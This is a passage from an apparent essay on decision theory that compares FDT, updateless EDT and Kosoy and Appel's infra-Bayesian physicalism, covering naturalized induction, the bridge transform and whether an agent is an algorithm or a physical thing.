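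MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between lesions and predictors where none exists. If a lesion affects both your choice and the contents of the box, FDT recommends taking both boxes. But if the lesion changes little by little until it becomes a predictor that reasons about you, a tiny physical change must at some point switch the advice to taking one box.

Demski answers that every theory based on expected utility has such switches, since a slight change can make one option better than another. This answer works only if dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be how much the probability that the box contains the million would rise if your function returned "one box" instead of "two boxes". The expected gain from one-boxing over two-boxing is *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If *d* rises gradually, the advice switches at *d* = 0.001, where the two options are equally good. But if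 a process either runs your algorithm or doesn't, *d* could jump from 0 to nearly 1, which would raise the expected gain by almost a million dollars. MacAskill's objection is therefore strong against implementation and much weaker against the other two links.

Demski thinks dependence may be easier to learn than critics assume. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation match every move. It might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. However, the robot would see the same matches whether it was learning about dependence or only correlation. Demski also warns that a structure learned by accident in this way may not be the one FDT needs.

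### Could UEDT use correlation instead?

UEDT can avoid naturalized induction in the same way, if we read a policy as a fact about a program. The agent then only has to know how closely each process correlates with the program, not which processes are instances of it. LZEDT does much the same for single acts, and Oesterheld calls it probably the most natural evidential version of a logical decision theory.

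UEDT requires probabilities that cover both mathematics and physics, and nobody has a fully satisfactory way to get them. But FDT requires them too, along with an account of what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. UEDT therefore meets Oesterheld's challenge at least as well as FDT. An agent avoids having to find itself in the world by skipping the update and treating its choice as the output of a program, and it can do both without FDT's interventions. The drawback is that UEDT also counts correlations that FDT is meant to exclude.

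### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) is the most developed formal treatment of naturalized induction. It doesn't assume a bridge or require anyone to draw a graph. It starts with hypotheses that are each a joint belief about what every program returns and what state the physical world is in. Different hypotheses can describe the physical world in different terms, such as particles or fields.

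A calculation called the *bridge transform* uses such a belief to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if we could tell from the state of the world what it returned. If its output could be different while everything physical stayed the same, the universe need not be running it.

We can apply this to One Button Per World. Suppose that the agent in world 2 presses her button with probability 0.7 if your program returns "press" and 0.1 if it returns "don't press", and that her pressing or not is the only physical fact in the hypothesis. We can then split her behavior into a part that is the same for both outputs and a part that differs:

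- Whatever your program returns, she presses with a probability of at least 0.1 and refrains with a probability of at least 0.3. The shared part is therefore 0.4.
- The remaining 0.6 goes to pressing if your program returns "press" and to refraining if it returns "don't press".

Only the shared part is compatible with your program not running, so the probability that world 2 is not running it is at most 0.4. In a two-outcome example like this, the probability that world 2 is running it is at least *q*. If *q* is 1, world 2 must be running your program. This removes the awkward case of an agent that always follows your function's output without being an instance of you, because a process that varies with the output counts as running the program.

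The beliefs have to be *infra-Bayesian*, which means the agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and prepares for the worst of them. This lets it leave a program's output completely open. With a single distribution, the transform fails and implies, more or less, that every program is always running.

Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent knows its own source code and has access to a computer, and that there are finitely many programs, physical states, acts, observations and time steps. They prove that the transform always exists, that applying it a second time adds nothing, and that a more detailed physical description never reduces what the transform reveals about the programs that are running. If an agent is separate from its environment, their method evaluates its policies in the usual way, provided that the environment doesn't respond to what the agent would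 do in situations that never arise.

They had not yet proved that such agents learn well or defined a natural simplicity prior over their hypotheses. These gaps matter because the theory relies on the joint beliefs as FDT relies on its graph. The theory shows how to locate the agent given a belief about programs and physics, but the agent must still learn the right belief.

Kosoy and Appel's theory is also closer to an evidential theory than to FDT in how it evaluates a policy. The agent keeps only the cases in which its program follows that policy, instead of intervening on the program's output. But Kosoy and Appel reject the fully updateless way of doing this because it would make the agent responsible for copies with false memories. The agent then couldn't trust its memory, so it couldn't learn. Their agent takes responsibility for its response to a history only in worlds that have actually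 run the agent through the earlier parts of that history.

The transform also cannot show for certain that a program is *not* running, because a closer look at the world could still reveal it. The theory therefore gives sensible results only if the agent's values never count it as bad that more programs are running. A selfish agent must then regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and welcome every extra copy of itself. Kosoy later called this conflict with ordinary human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

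Kosoy and Appel also ask whether it is an objective fact that a program is running. If an agent's hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, the transform counts that fact as part of the physical world, so the answer seems to depend on what the agent knows. They reply that the agent is part of the world, so any fact it has learned is recorded there, and another agent that knew this would have to agree. They leave a proper theory of such agreement to future work, so Oesterheld's doubt about whether there are objective facts about which programs are running remains unresolved.

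### Is an agent an algorithm or a physical thing?

The 2026 essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that supporters of FDT have to say what they think an agent is. In its example, Omega threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Omega loses something by making the threat, so it makes it only if it predicts that you will pay. Everyone can agree that you should have committed to refusing. But if you are an AI that someone created a moment ago, you never had a chance to commit, so why should you refuse now?

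The essay gives three possible answers. There may be other branches of reality where your refusal protects you from blackmail. Your refusal may make it true that Omega never threatened you. Or you may be an abstract computation whose output determines whether the threat happens in the physical world. Each answer is a claim about what exists, and the essay criticizes the FDT paper for presenting the theory as if it needed no such claim. The essay also quotes Garrabrant's view that the paper is mainly about identifying with your algorithm. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a summary of the author's essays on the subject, adds that the metaphysics FDT needs is true.

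Some readers replied that an agent can choose the act that belongs to the best strategy without believing that other worlds are real. One compared this to poker, where a good strategy may require you to fold on certain rolls of a die, and nobody asks in which world the fold helps. The essay's author answered that poker players usually meet repeatedly, so they gain from being hard to predict. The comparison is also flawed because refusing Omega brings a definite loss, while following the die loses nothing on average. In equilibrium, a player who folds at random expects to do equally well by folding or raising.

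The readers are right that an agent can use FDT's formula without deciding what it is. But whether the agent is exempt from naturalized induction does depend on what it is, because a physical thing exists in only some worlds, and identifying those worlds requires a bridge hypothesis.

Commenting on the 2026 essay, Dai pointed out that the first post on updateless decision theory stated its assumptions openly, and suggested treating all mathematical structures as real by default. Dai now thinks this picture explains why an agent wouldn't update on observations, since every possible world is still there to care about, but doesn't explain why it would ignore mathematical facts, since a world in which a sum has the wrong answer seemingly can't exist.

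The algorithmic view seemed necessary to Dai, who did not see how else to define the consequences of an act. An AI that knows its source code can define them as whatever follows from "this code returns that act", but no agent could know every detail of itself as a physical system. A critic answered that a vague definition can still be useful. You can ask, without a complete description of your brain, what to expect if it goes through the process you call "deciding to press". Dai admits that it is unclear how to apply the algorithmic view to people, since they don't know their source code.

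In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek shows that the same choice arises inside FDT's formula. "My decision algorithm" can refer to the particular function you actually use. That function has the same outputs in every world, so supposing that it returned something else is supposing something impossible. The phrase can also refer to whichever algorithm you use in the world under consideration. You could have used a different one, so the supposition is possible on this reading, and Kocurek thinks FDT would still give the advice its supporters want in the standard problems.

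Kocurek argues that the second meaning suits most people, because they don't know which algorithm they use, while the first may suit an AI that can read its own code. But "whichever algorithm you use" refers to something only in worlds where you exist, so someone who adopts this meaning avoids impossible suppositions but has to find themselves in each world, as a follower of EDT does. Oesterheld's exemption is therefore most plausible for an agent that knows its own source code.
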